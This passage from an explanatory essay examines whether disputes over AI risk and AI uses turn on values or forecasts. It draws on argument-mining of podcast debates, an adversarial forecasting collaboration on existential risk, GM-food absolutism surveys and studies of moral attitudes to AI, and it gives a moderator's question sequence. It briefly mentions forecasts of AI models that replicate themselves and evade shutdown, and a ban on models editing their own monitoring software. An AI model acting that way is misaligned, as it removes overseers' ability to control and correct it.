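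Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The two probably do agree about extinction, but the extracted arguments are weak evidence for this. Neither argument contains a value premise, whether stated or supplied by the models, so comparing them could not have revealed a disagreement about values.

The two conclusions are also less opposed than they look. LeCun says that engineers can manage the risk, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Two people could accept both statements, yet one might think the benefits of AI justify a small permanent risk while the other thinks no such risk is tolerable. They would disagree about how much safety is enough, which is partly a question of value, and the list of roots omits this question.

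It is also doubtful that the disagreement labelled derivative depends on the root one. Yampolskiy argues that a safe superintelligence would need software that stays free of errors for a century or more, and he could still argue this if he accepted that AI will improve gradually. A moderator using such a list in a live debate would do well to ask the speakers whether settling the root disagreement would settle the others.

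### Altman against Dalio

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the change will lead to a better and richer society and is no cause for concern. Dalio agrees that automation is beneficial on average but wants governments to treat its effects on workers as an emergency, because he expects dangerous inequality that will not correct itself.

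The models found four roots of the disagreement. Two are causal questions about whether the gains will spread widely or concentrate, and whether displaced workers will recover without a deliberate policy. The other two are value questions about whether the transition is desirable on balance, given the harm to social stability, and whether it calls for urgent action even if it benefits people on average.

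Economists could study what happens to displaced workers, and their findings might make the value questions less pressing. If most truck drivers who lost their jobs soon found equally good ones, Dalio would have little reason to demand an emergency plan, even if he and Altman still disagreed about what society owes people who lose from a beneficial change. If most of the drivers stayed poor, whether the two men supported the same policy would depend on that disagreement.

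A third pair differed only over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, doubts that relief from an artificial partner counts as the good Kuyda is trying to measure, though he does not dispute her measurements. Better data on loneliness would not change his mind, much as the trial of patients' understanding would not have answered the nurse who thought patients were owed a human being.

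### Where most of the roots lie

Across all incompatible pairs, causal premises and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots on existential risk and more than four-fifths on jobs. The table compares each type's share of roots with its share of all premises in the same arguments. If clashes occurred at random among the premises, the two shares would match. Definitions make up the small remainder.

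| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of roots | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

The speakers cited many facts but seldom disputed each other's. On jobs, they mainly disagreed about whether AI will follow earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs and created many more. Values accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises, but they were still the root of one in nine disagreements about existential risk, which is a substantial share.

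AI companionship was the only topic on which values and definitions accounted for more than their expected share of clashes. Values made up 33.4% of clashes, compared with 25.6% of premises, and definitions slightly exceeded their expected share. But Koçak and colleagues had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this topic, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even here, causal roots were the most common, at 42.3%.

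### The values nobody stated

Speakers stated 95.1% of their forecasts explicitly. They left out value premises more often than any other type, and the models had to supply 42.5% of them. A count based on what speakers said may therefore miss conflicts over values.

Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered the missing premises and included them in the comparison, so an unstated value could still register as a clash. This answers part of the worry. When a guest says "this will throw millions out of work, so we need a plan", the models can add that throwing millions out of work is bad. But they add only what the spoken argument needs to make sense, and a recast argument makes sense without the original objection. The woman who finds it degrading for a machine to decide asylum claims, but talks only about its mistakes, needs just the premise that mistakes are bad, so her real objection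 would never enter the data. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge the general point when they say they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion.

The evaluative category is also broad, since it covers both judgements of outcomes, such as "mass unemployment is bad", and judgements of actions, such as "it is wrong to deceive a customer". The models coded these separately, but the published figures pool them, so the 11.1% doesn't show how many of the clashes involved objections to actions themselves.

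The evaluative category also includes some views about evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models labelled this premise evaluative. That fits the earlier point that a standard of proof depends partly on which mistakes a person thinks are worse. But Andreessen might share all of his opponents' moral views and still demand more proof than they do.

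Koçak and colleagues have another reply to the worry about hidden values. They point to a separate project in which people with opposing views on AI risk debated each other directly for about two months. They argue that unstated values had every opportunity to surface there, and that project also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs.

### An experiment in changing minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran that project in April and May 2023. One of its researchers, the economist Ezra Karger, explains the motive for such work in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger says that people debating AI policy assume the risks are "big enough to matter" but rarely state the belief they start from.

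The institute had held a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which AI experts gave much higher probabilities of an AI disaster than *superforecasters* did. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate prediction. Neither group persuaded the other. The 2023 project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it went, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025.

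Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated in an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

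The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small movement came from outside the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI risk that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4.

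Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Most people on both sides were satisfied with the other side as a group, though three concerned participants and one sceptic were not.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often end without a clear winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and Isch and colleagues classed the other 41% or so as saying it was complicated. One scholar said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held, which can be worth knowing even if nobody gives up a theory.

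### Measuring a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should assign if the event did not happen.

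In one of their examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it does not, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the old one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average came to 20%, she would already expect the news to lower her estimate and ought to lower it now.

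One real question much like this was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would have moved their own risk estimate to 6% if it happened.

A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect. An alien landing would change many people's estimates of many things, but nobody should plan a debate around it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore score each question by its *value of information*, the size of the change that each answer would cause, averaged according to how likely the answers are. They measure the size of a change from an old probability p to a new probability q with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

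D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This gives a one-point change more weight near 0% than near 50%. In the example, the fall to 6.2% has a size of 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% a size of 0.006, so the question scores

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006 ≈ 0.029.

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.562 for the same person, so the question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. The best question on the list was worth at least that share of an oracle's value for half the concerned participants, and at least 9.5% for half the sceptics.

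These scores measure changes in belief, and a person's belief can change a lot without affecting the policy she supports. Suppose the woman at 25% favours any restriction that prevents a risk above 2%. She would support the restriction whether her estimate moved to 6.2% or 29.7%, so the event is not a crux for her view of it. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to either 3.4% or 0.4%. If the event happened, a sceptic with the same threshold would go from opposing the restriction to supporting it, although the estimate would have risen by only 2.4 points.

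### The best shared crux

Because a question can matter to both sides without bringing them closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between every pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. By this measure, the best question was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting.

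They work through the numbers for one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that testers would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining their estimates gives about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the 2023 gap, a reduction of roughly 5%.

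If testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they did in 2023. The expected convergence comes from the case where the abilities don't appear for years and Yael becomes less worried. Although a "yes" could come at any time, a "no" won't be certain until the end of 2030. Legislators who want this question to bring the two sides together may have to wait until then, and even then most of the gap would remain.

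The median person on either side would have learned nothing from the answers to questions on several popular topics, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would have learned something if superforecasters became more worried, but nothing if alignment researchers became less worried.

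The two groups' forecasts were closer for the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

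Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that a deeper difference lies behind these numbers. The concerned participants were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations and expected the world to change slowly. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would kill everyone, after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would go on surviving alongside something much smarter than itself.

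### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the project's questions run until 2030. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by then. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%.

By the participants' own account, learning whether AI will make a mathematical breakthrough should barely affect their disagreement. The question had no value of information for the median sceptic and only 0.3% of the value of an oracle for the median concerned participant. Someone who cites such a breakthrough as a reason for sceptics to worry more would first have to explain why skill at mathematics makes AI more likely to kill people.

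The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the earlier tournament, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but AI progress surprised both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

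This record gives a moderator no good reason to side with either group on existential risk. The experts' Olympiad date was closer but still years too late. Underestimating AI's abilities is also a different mistake from underestimating its dangers, and a sceptic can admit the first while pointing out that no catastrophe has followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that the 2030 questions should show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks. Even a clear answer would not settle how far to trust those people's forecasts for 2100.

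### Whether these disputes are about values

Koçak and colleagues infer from both studies that disagreements about AI risk are "not primarily moral conflicts". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the podcast's guests mostly gave conflicting accounts of what AI will do and why. This is useful to know because people often assume that their opponents don't care about the same things. But it is less informative about policy disputes because of how the researchers set up each study.

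Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, terms that usually describe what people expect to happen. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration selected people by their forecasts even more directly. They chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. Because they picked people for their conflicting forecasts, they were almost certain to find that forecasts divided the two groups. A religious critic who thinks building superintelligence is an offence against human dignity, but has no opinion about how likely it is to kill everyone, would have belonged to neither group.

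The type of conclusion probably also affects how often values cause a disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy made claims about whether people can control AI, and an argument for such a claim needs no value premise. Dalio said that governments must act, and half the roots in his disagreement with Altman were about values. One pair proves little, but the idea is easy to test because Koçak and colleagues have released their data. Someone could separate the conclusions that recommend a policy from those that only predict, and check whether values cause more of the clashes among the recommendations.

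The adversarial collaboration included questions about policy, but these asked whether governments would adopt a measure and how high the risk would be if they did. For example, the median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if an enforced international pause of at least six months took place by 2030, and at about 22% if it did not. These estimates do not show that concerned participants wanted a pause, or even that they thought a pause would cause the whole reduction. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that most participants treated such events as signs of what the world would be like. A pause might suggest that governments had started to take the danger seriously, which alone could make a worried person more hopeful.

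Some sceptics' comments about policy fit badly with the idea that probabilities explain the whole disagreement. One remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both were "too damn high". The median forecast for a disaster of that size was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. So this sceptic could give a probability about thirty times lower than the concerned participants did and still want the same policies from governments.

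These remarks also give some support to the view that the two groups share values, since this sceptic seems to fear mass death as much as anyone. If so, eight weeks of argument about probabilities addressed a difference that had little effect on what this person wanted governments to do. Someone like David, who opposes a restriction whatever the risk, could have answered the project's main question with 1% or 25% without having to give his reason for opposing it.

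## Testing whether an objection depends on its forecast

A moderator can find out whether a person who opposes a restriction is like David by asking them to suppose that the risk is much higher than they think. Similarly, a moderator can ask someone who objects to an AI system whether they would still object if the harm they fear did not happen.

The question is hard for the woman who finds it degrading for a machine to decide asylum claims but talks in public about its mistakes. She has to imagine an accurate machine, which she may think impossible, and then say how she would judge it. Psychologists have argued for a decade about how far to trust people's answers to such questions, with much of the debate focused on genetically modified (GM) food.

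### The survey question

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of Americans from the summer of 2013. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The most important was that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The others were "I do not oppose this", that allowing a little of it is just as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that it would be wrong even in a country where nobody objected. The statements come from research on *protected values*, values that people say they will not trade for money or other practical benefits.

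Scott and colleagues classified 803 people. Of these, 515 (64%) opposed GM, and 366 of the opponents (71%) wanted it banned whatever the benefits and risks. These "absolutists", 46% of everyone classified, said their objection to GM did not depend on its consequences.

Some of the answers suggest that people read the statements loosely. The researchers excluded 56 people who said both that they did not oppose GM and that it should be banned regardless. The statements also covered plants and animals together, so people who objected only to engineered animals could not say so. When the researchers asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% of the people they could classify were absolutists. Probably few of them had considered a fishing village with nothing else to eat. Many may have agreed with the statement because it was the strongest way available to express disapproval.

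The researchers later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found even higher rates of consequence insensitivity among opponents (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*). Their 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, which seems to be about the same surveys, gave the results as shares of all respondents.

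| Country | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents | Consequence-insensitive share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.3% | 53% |
| Germany | 87.4% | 73% |
| France | 93.1% | 85% |

Consequence-insensitive opponents were less willing than other opponents to eat GM food, more in favour of restricting it and readier to campaign against it. Their answers therefore reflect a real difference between the two groups, but it might be a difference in how strongly they feel. Someone who objected only because they thought GM food was very dangerous would also refuse to eat it and might well join a campaign.

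### Do people mean it?

Gray and Schein (2016) argue in *No Absolutism Here* against taking these answers at face value. They could not find one anti-GM pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while admitting that it had benefits. Opponents of GM food think it causes cancer and ruins the environment. When asked to suppose that the benefits are great and the risks minor, they have to imagine a world they don't believe in, and people are bad at predicting how they would react to unfamiliar situations.

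To show the problem, Gray and Schein ask whether child prostitution should be banned no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone will say yes. By the survey's standard, they count as insensitive to harm, even though they object because of the harm to children.

Gray and Schein also reanalysed the original data. Absolutists who saw greater risks in GM food were more likely to want it restricted. This link was somewhat stronger among absolutists than among other opponents (a coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41, where 0 means no link). Gray and Schein argue that the link should have been weaker if absolutists ignored consequences.

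The three researchers replied that refusing to trade something away is different from seeing no harm in it. People who would ban child prostitution whatever its benefits know that it is harmful, but they refuse to weigh the harm against anything. By this definition, a person can be an absolutist and also fear GM food, so the link between fear and support for restrictions proves nothing either way. The researchers suggested that the link was stronger among absolutists because people with strong moral convictions tend to adjust their factual beliefs to fit those convictions.

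The two sides also disagreed about disgust, which Scott and colleagues thought lay behind much of the absolutism. Gray and Schein calculated that, across the whole sample, perceived risk explained 24 times as much of the variation in support for restrictions as disgust did. They squared the two coefficients, which overstates the stronger predictor's share when the two overlap. Scott and colleagues used a method that divides up the overlap and got a ratio of just under four. Perceived risk was still the better predictor of support for restrictions, but disgust better predicted which opponents would call their opposition absolute.

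None of these calculations can show whether the fear or the objection came first. A man may want GM food banned because he fears it, or he may fear it because he already thinks it is wrong. To tell these apart, researchers have to change what people believe about the risk and see whether their objection changes too.

Scott and colleagues had tried something like this in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Before answering the survey question, some read and rated ten arguments for GM food, including one that it could prevent blindness among poor children who lack vitamin A. The others answered the question first. Of those who read the arguments first, 29% gave the absolutist answer, compared with 35% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. But opponents found the arguments unpersuasive, so most of them had probably not come to believe that GM food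 was safe and useful. The pilot shows that reading ten arguments has little effect on people's answers, but it doesn't show what opponents would think if they were convinced.

In five studies reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, Edward Royzman and colleagues (2020) found that most supposed absolutists either misunderstood the key statement or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

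The screening may have removed some real absolutists, because a person with a protected value might fail to answer a question about trade-offs if she finds the trade offensive, and researchers recognise protected values by that reaction. The result about the imagined world is harder to explain away. If most opponents would accept GM food once they pictured it as safe, then safety was a crux for most of them, and the 71% is better evidence of how many people will say "no matter what" when they feel strongly. It is a poor estimate of how many had a deontic objection.

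### The moralization of AI

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, including Inbar, have applied the same approach to AI. Their working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, went through several versions in 2025 and 2026 and reports four studies.

One version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* begins with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about GM food and vaccines did. Another version adds that moral language surged after companies launched products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This is evidence about how journalists write. When a journalist calls a chatbot dangerous or wicked in a headline, we can't tell from that whether readers would still object to a safe one.

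The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed each use. Most opponents said their view would not change whatever the consequences. Most also said the use was equally wrong however much AI was used, and that it would be wrong everywhere. In an early version covering four uses, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* names three for which most opponents disregarded risks and benefits: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

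Most opponents of an AI use can still be a small part of the public. If two-thirds of the opponents of each use were consequence-insensitive, they would make up 4% of the public for a use that 6% of people oppose, and about 29% for one that 44% oppose. A politician who hears that opposition to AI is mostly moral could easily think this group is much larger than it is.

People who moralized AI typically defended their opposition in practical terms. This is the most direct survey evidence that recasting is common, and it fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that guests on the podcast left out value premises more often than any other kind. But the survey result has more than one explanation. A graphic designer who thinks AI art is wrong in itself may complain about its quality because she expects a practical complaint to be more persuasive. She may also sincerely believe that it is bad art, and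 mention this first because it is easier to put into words. She would be recasting only if she argued as though her objection depended on the quality.

People who moralized AI art also tended to moralize legal AI. Answers about the different uses fitted a single *latent factor*, an underlying quantity that researchers infer from how answers to separate questions vary together. The early version took this as support for the idea that a moral attitude to AI comes first and shapes people's later arguments about its effects.

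A single factor does not establish that order, because a general belief about consequences could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that AI companies cut corners and that their products generate false information will expect trouble from a legal assistant, a companion app and an image generator alike. *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk by Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, therefore goes too far when it says that practical worry cannot explain why people resist such different uses.

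The last study tested whether these attitudes predict what people do. The researchers went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralizing AI, a fairly large difference, used it 42% less. For example, if people with average scores used AI on 50 out of 100 essays, those one standard deviation higher would use it on about 29.

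This is good evidence that people meant their survey answers, since they gave up something useful, many of them more than a year later. It is weaker evidence that their objection was deontic. A teacher who thinks AI is unreliable would also grade by hand, and might not believe a researcher who told her the tool would help. Declining to use AI is also a much smaller step than wanting to forbid others to use it.

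### Risk, benefit and other qualities

In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) looked at which features of a use of AI predicted how acceptable people found it, rather than asking people whether consequences mattered to them.

The 589 American participants each judged twelve uses of AI from a list of 100. For each use, they marked whether it was risky, created benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Then they rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31.

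The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. So the consequences people expect are closely tied to which uses they accept, but a model with only those consequences fails to predict about 30% of the variation.

One of the 100 items shows how this works. It describes a company that deliberately gives an AI false training data so that it will produce biased results. Of the people who rated it, 57% called it risky, 45% said it benefited someone, 95% called it dishonest, 34% called it unnatural and 40% said it reduced accountability. Eriksson and colleagues published the weight of each quality for the 20 items about how people treat AI systems, and those weights give a predicted rating of

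6.44 − (2.01 × 0.57) + (0.26 × 0.45) − (2.73 × 0.95) − (2.74 × 0.34) − (0.81 × 0.40) ≈ 1.56.

The actual average was 1.50. The formula predicts that it would have been 2.71 if nobody had called the practice risky, still well below the neutral point of 4, and 4.16 if nobody had called it dishonest. On these figures, reassuring people about the risk would do little to improve their opinion of this practice, because they object mainly to its dishonesty.

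The formula only summarizes how 20 items differ from each other, and nobody in the study made the practice safer and asked again. The categories also overlap. "Reduces accountability" may be an objection in itself or a prediction that injured people will have nobody to sue, and calling a practice "risky" can be a way of expressing dislike.

Eriksson and colleagues tested that last possibility. If people decide that they dislike a use and then tick every bad quality on the list, the qualities will predict acceptability without explaining it. The researchers therefore measured each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two results, so that a use could not look riskier merely because more people disliked it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half as much as before.

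Some of that fall may be noise. With 589 people rating twelve items each, every use had about 70 ratings, and hardly anyone can have accepted the least popular uses, so averages based on those few people's ratings are unreliable. The check still suggests that attitudes influence how people judge risk and benefit. People on opposite sides broadly agreed about which uses were riskiest (a correlation of 0.69 between their ratings) but agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). A debate about AI may therefore need to spend more time on the benefits each side expects than on the dangers.

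These results are compatible with the finding of a single moral attitude to AI, because one study compared people and the other compared uses. Oldemburgo de Mello's team found that some people are warier of AI than others across its uses, while Eriksson's team found that some uses bother nearly everyone more than others do. A person may dislike all uses of AI on principle and still think the risky ones are worse.

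People with more experience of AI also accepted more uses of it, though the correlation was modest (0.22). This could be because using AI reassures people or because people who already approve of AI use it more.

### When the moral view comes first

The reply to Gray and Schein relied on the idea that people adjust their factual beliefs to suit their moral ones. If this is common, nobody can identify the basis of an objection just by asking the person who holds it. The woman who objects to automated asylum decisions may sincerely expect the machine to make many mistakes partly because she finds the idea degrading.

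In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto compared people's moral judgments of acts with their beliefs about the consequences. They used invented dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others, and real controversies such as capital punishment. The more inherently immoral people thought an act was, the less good and more harm they expected it to do. Moral judgments and expected consequences were most closely aligned among people with strong moral convictions and among those who said they knew a lot about the topic.

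That could have happened because people judged the acts by their expected effects. So Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment is either inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays gave no information about the punishment's costs or benefits, but the moral arguments still changed what participants believed about them.

Kai Barron, Anna Becker and Steffen Huck reached a similar conclusion in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, a preregistered online experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. They found that moral values influenced people's beliefs about facts in ways that depended on their political leanings and pushed the two sides further apart. People did not distort their beliefs in the same way when given a financial incentive to do so. An opponent accused of distorting the facts for money may therefore be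 influenced more by moral conviction.

This happens to supporters as well as critics. A software developer who thinks people have a right to publish whatever they build may underestimate the danger of publishing it, without noticing that the principle has affected the estimate. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) looked for consequence-insensitive beliefs among supporters of the crops as well as opponents, using a German sample of 3,025 people. Moderators of debates about AI also need to question both sides, because questioning only the objectors will reveal hidden principles only among them.

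### Questions to ask

A moderator has an advantage over a survey because people can say when a question confuses them. The following sequence uses that advantage. It is written for the woman who objects to the asylum machine but should work for most objections to an AI system.

1. *What do you expect to go wrong, and how would we find out?* She says that the machine will reject more genuine refugees than officials do. A trial could check this by having experienced judges review a sample of both.
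2. *What result would convince you that it makes fewer mistakes?* If she can name one, she can imagine the case that the next question describes. If she says that no trial could convince her, the moderator should find out why before going on. She may distrust the agency that would run it.
3. *Suppose you had seen that result. Would you still object?* If she would not, the disagreement is about accuracy and the trial is worth running.
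4. *Is there some other harm you would still expect?* She may fear that the agency will use the machine to cut legal aid. The moderator should add this to the supposition, so that she is judging an accurate machine with legal aid intact. Removing one harm at a time can go on all evening.
5. *Would you object to an official who made as many mistakes as you expect from the machine?* This keeps the harm and takes away the machine.
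6. *Could any benefit be large enough to change your mind?* Suppose families now wait two years in a camp for a decision and the machine would give them one in a week. If she would accept it then, she has a principle with a limit, and forecasts about waiting times matter to her.
7. *To a supporter: how many mistakes would make you give up on the machine?* Someone who cannot name any number may also be defending a principle.

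Researchers can turn the third question into an experiment by telling different people different things about how well a system works, as some have done with the error rates of autonomous weapons. A moderator can only ask people to suppose that the system works a certain way, which is a weaker test, but can also ask follow-up questions.

### How the answers can mislead

The third question is the usual test, but when asked alone it can make an honest person look evasive. In a hypothetical case, four people all oppose the current machine and expect it to make many mistakes. The moderator asks each of them about an accurate machine and about a human official who makes many mistakes.

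| Person | An accurate machine | An official who makes many mistakes | What the objection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | accepts | objects | mistakes |
| Farid | objects | accepts | having a machine decide |
| Hana | objects | objects | either one is enough |
| Jonas | accepts | accepts | the two together |

Farid and Hana both object to an accurate machine, but Hana also cares about mistakes and would object to a human who made them. Farid does not share that concern. Hana has two independent reasons, each sufficient by itself, so she still objects when the machine is accurate. A moderator who considered only the accurate machine might wrongly conclude that neither of them really cared about mistakes. Hana would mislead people only if she said that accuracy was her whole case.

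Jonas can accept mistakes if a person has to answer for them, and he can accept a machine that rarely makes any, so either keeping the official or making the machine more accurate would satisfy him. Elena would insist on accuracy whoever decides, so the two could disagree about a compromise that put an official in charge of the same error-prone process.

People can also say "no matter what" without holding a deontic objection. An employee might describe the ban on models editing their own monitoring software as absolute, even though managers adopted it because of its results. A moderator can check for this by asking why the rule allows no exceptions.

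The moderator's wording can affect the answer too. In persuasion experiments on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports that moral messages made people's attitudes more based on right and wrong, while practical messages made them less so. A moderator who opens with a speech about human dignity may therefore create some of the principled objections that the questions then uncover.

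Finally, showing that an objection is principled does not show whether it is a good one. According to the Heterodox Academy announcement, moralization makes people ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as already settled. That fairly describes someone who rejects a sound trial because she dislikes its result. But the woman has not ignored the evidence if she accepts that the machine is accurate and still thinks it degrades the people it judges.

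Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, grants that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. Supporters of the asylum machine can discuss that question with the woman. They could point out that an exhausted official who spends four minutes on a file may not show an applicant much respect either, and ask her what she thinks a person owes an applicant when deciding whether to send them home.

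## Autonomous weapons: dignity and error rates

The woman who objects to automated asylum decisions has to imagine an accurate machine. In the dispute over autonomous weapons, researchers have told people that a machine was accurate and recorded what they chose.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. According to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), armed forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and both sides have used them in Ukraine. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty against such weapons. It argues that machines will kill civilians by mistake and that no machine should decide to kill a person. Better engineering could answer the first argument but not the second.

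### Objections that better machines would answer

The International Committee of the Red Cross separates ethical objections based on the limits of the technology from those that would remain no matter how good it became. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, call these *contingent* and *non-contingent* concerns. An example of a contingent concern is that a weapon can't tell a farmer from a fighter, while the objection that a machine should not choose who dies is non-contingent.

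An objection to autonomous weapons can concern consequences rather than moral duties and still not depend on the weapons' error rates. Some critics fear that countries will go to war more readily once machines do the fighting. More accurate machines would not remove this concern and might make the problem worse.

Objections about responsibility can be of either kind. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a wedding. One objection is that the families will get nothing, which a law making the state pay for every such death would resolve. Another is that somebody ought to deserve the blame but nobody does, because the commander could not foresee what the drone would do. Compensation would not resolve that objection. Some scholars deny that this gap in responsibility exists, because they think programmers and commanders remain responsible if they disregard the laws of war when they design or launch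 the weapon.

### Arkin's claim

The laws of war allow attacks on fighters but forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, a rule lawyers call the principle of *distinction*. Many critics say machines cannot follow it, because whether someone is a civilian depends on what they are doing and why, which sensors do not record.

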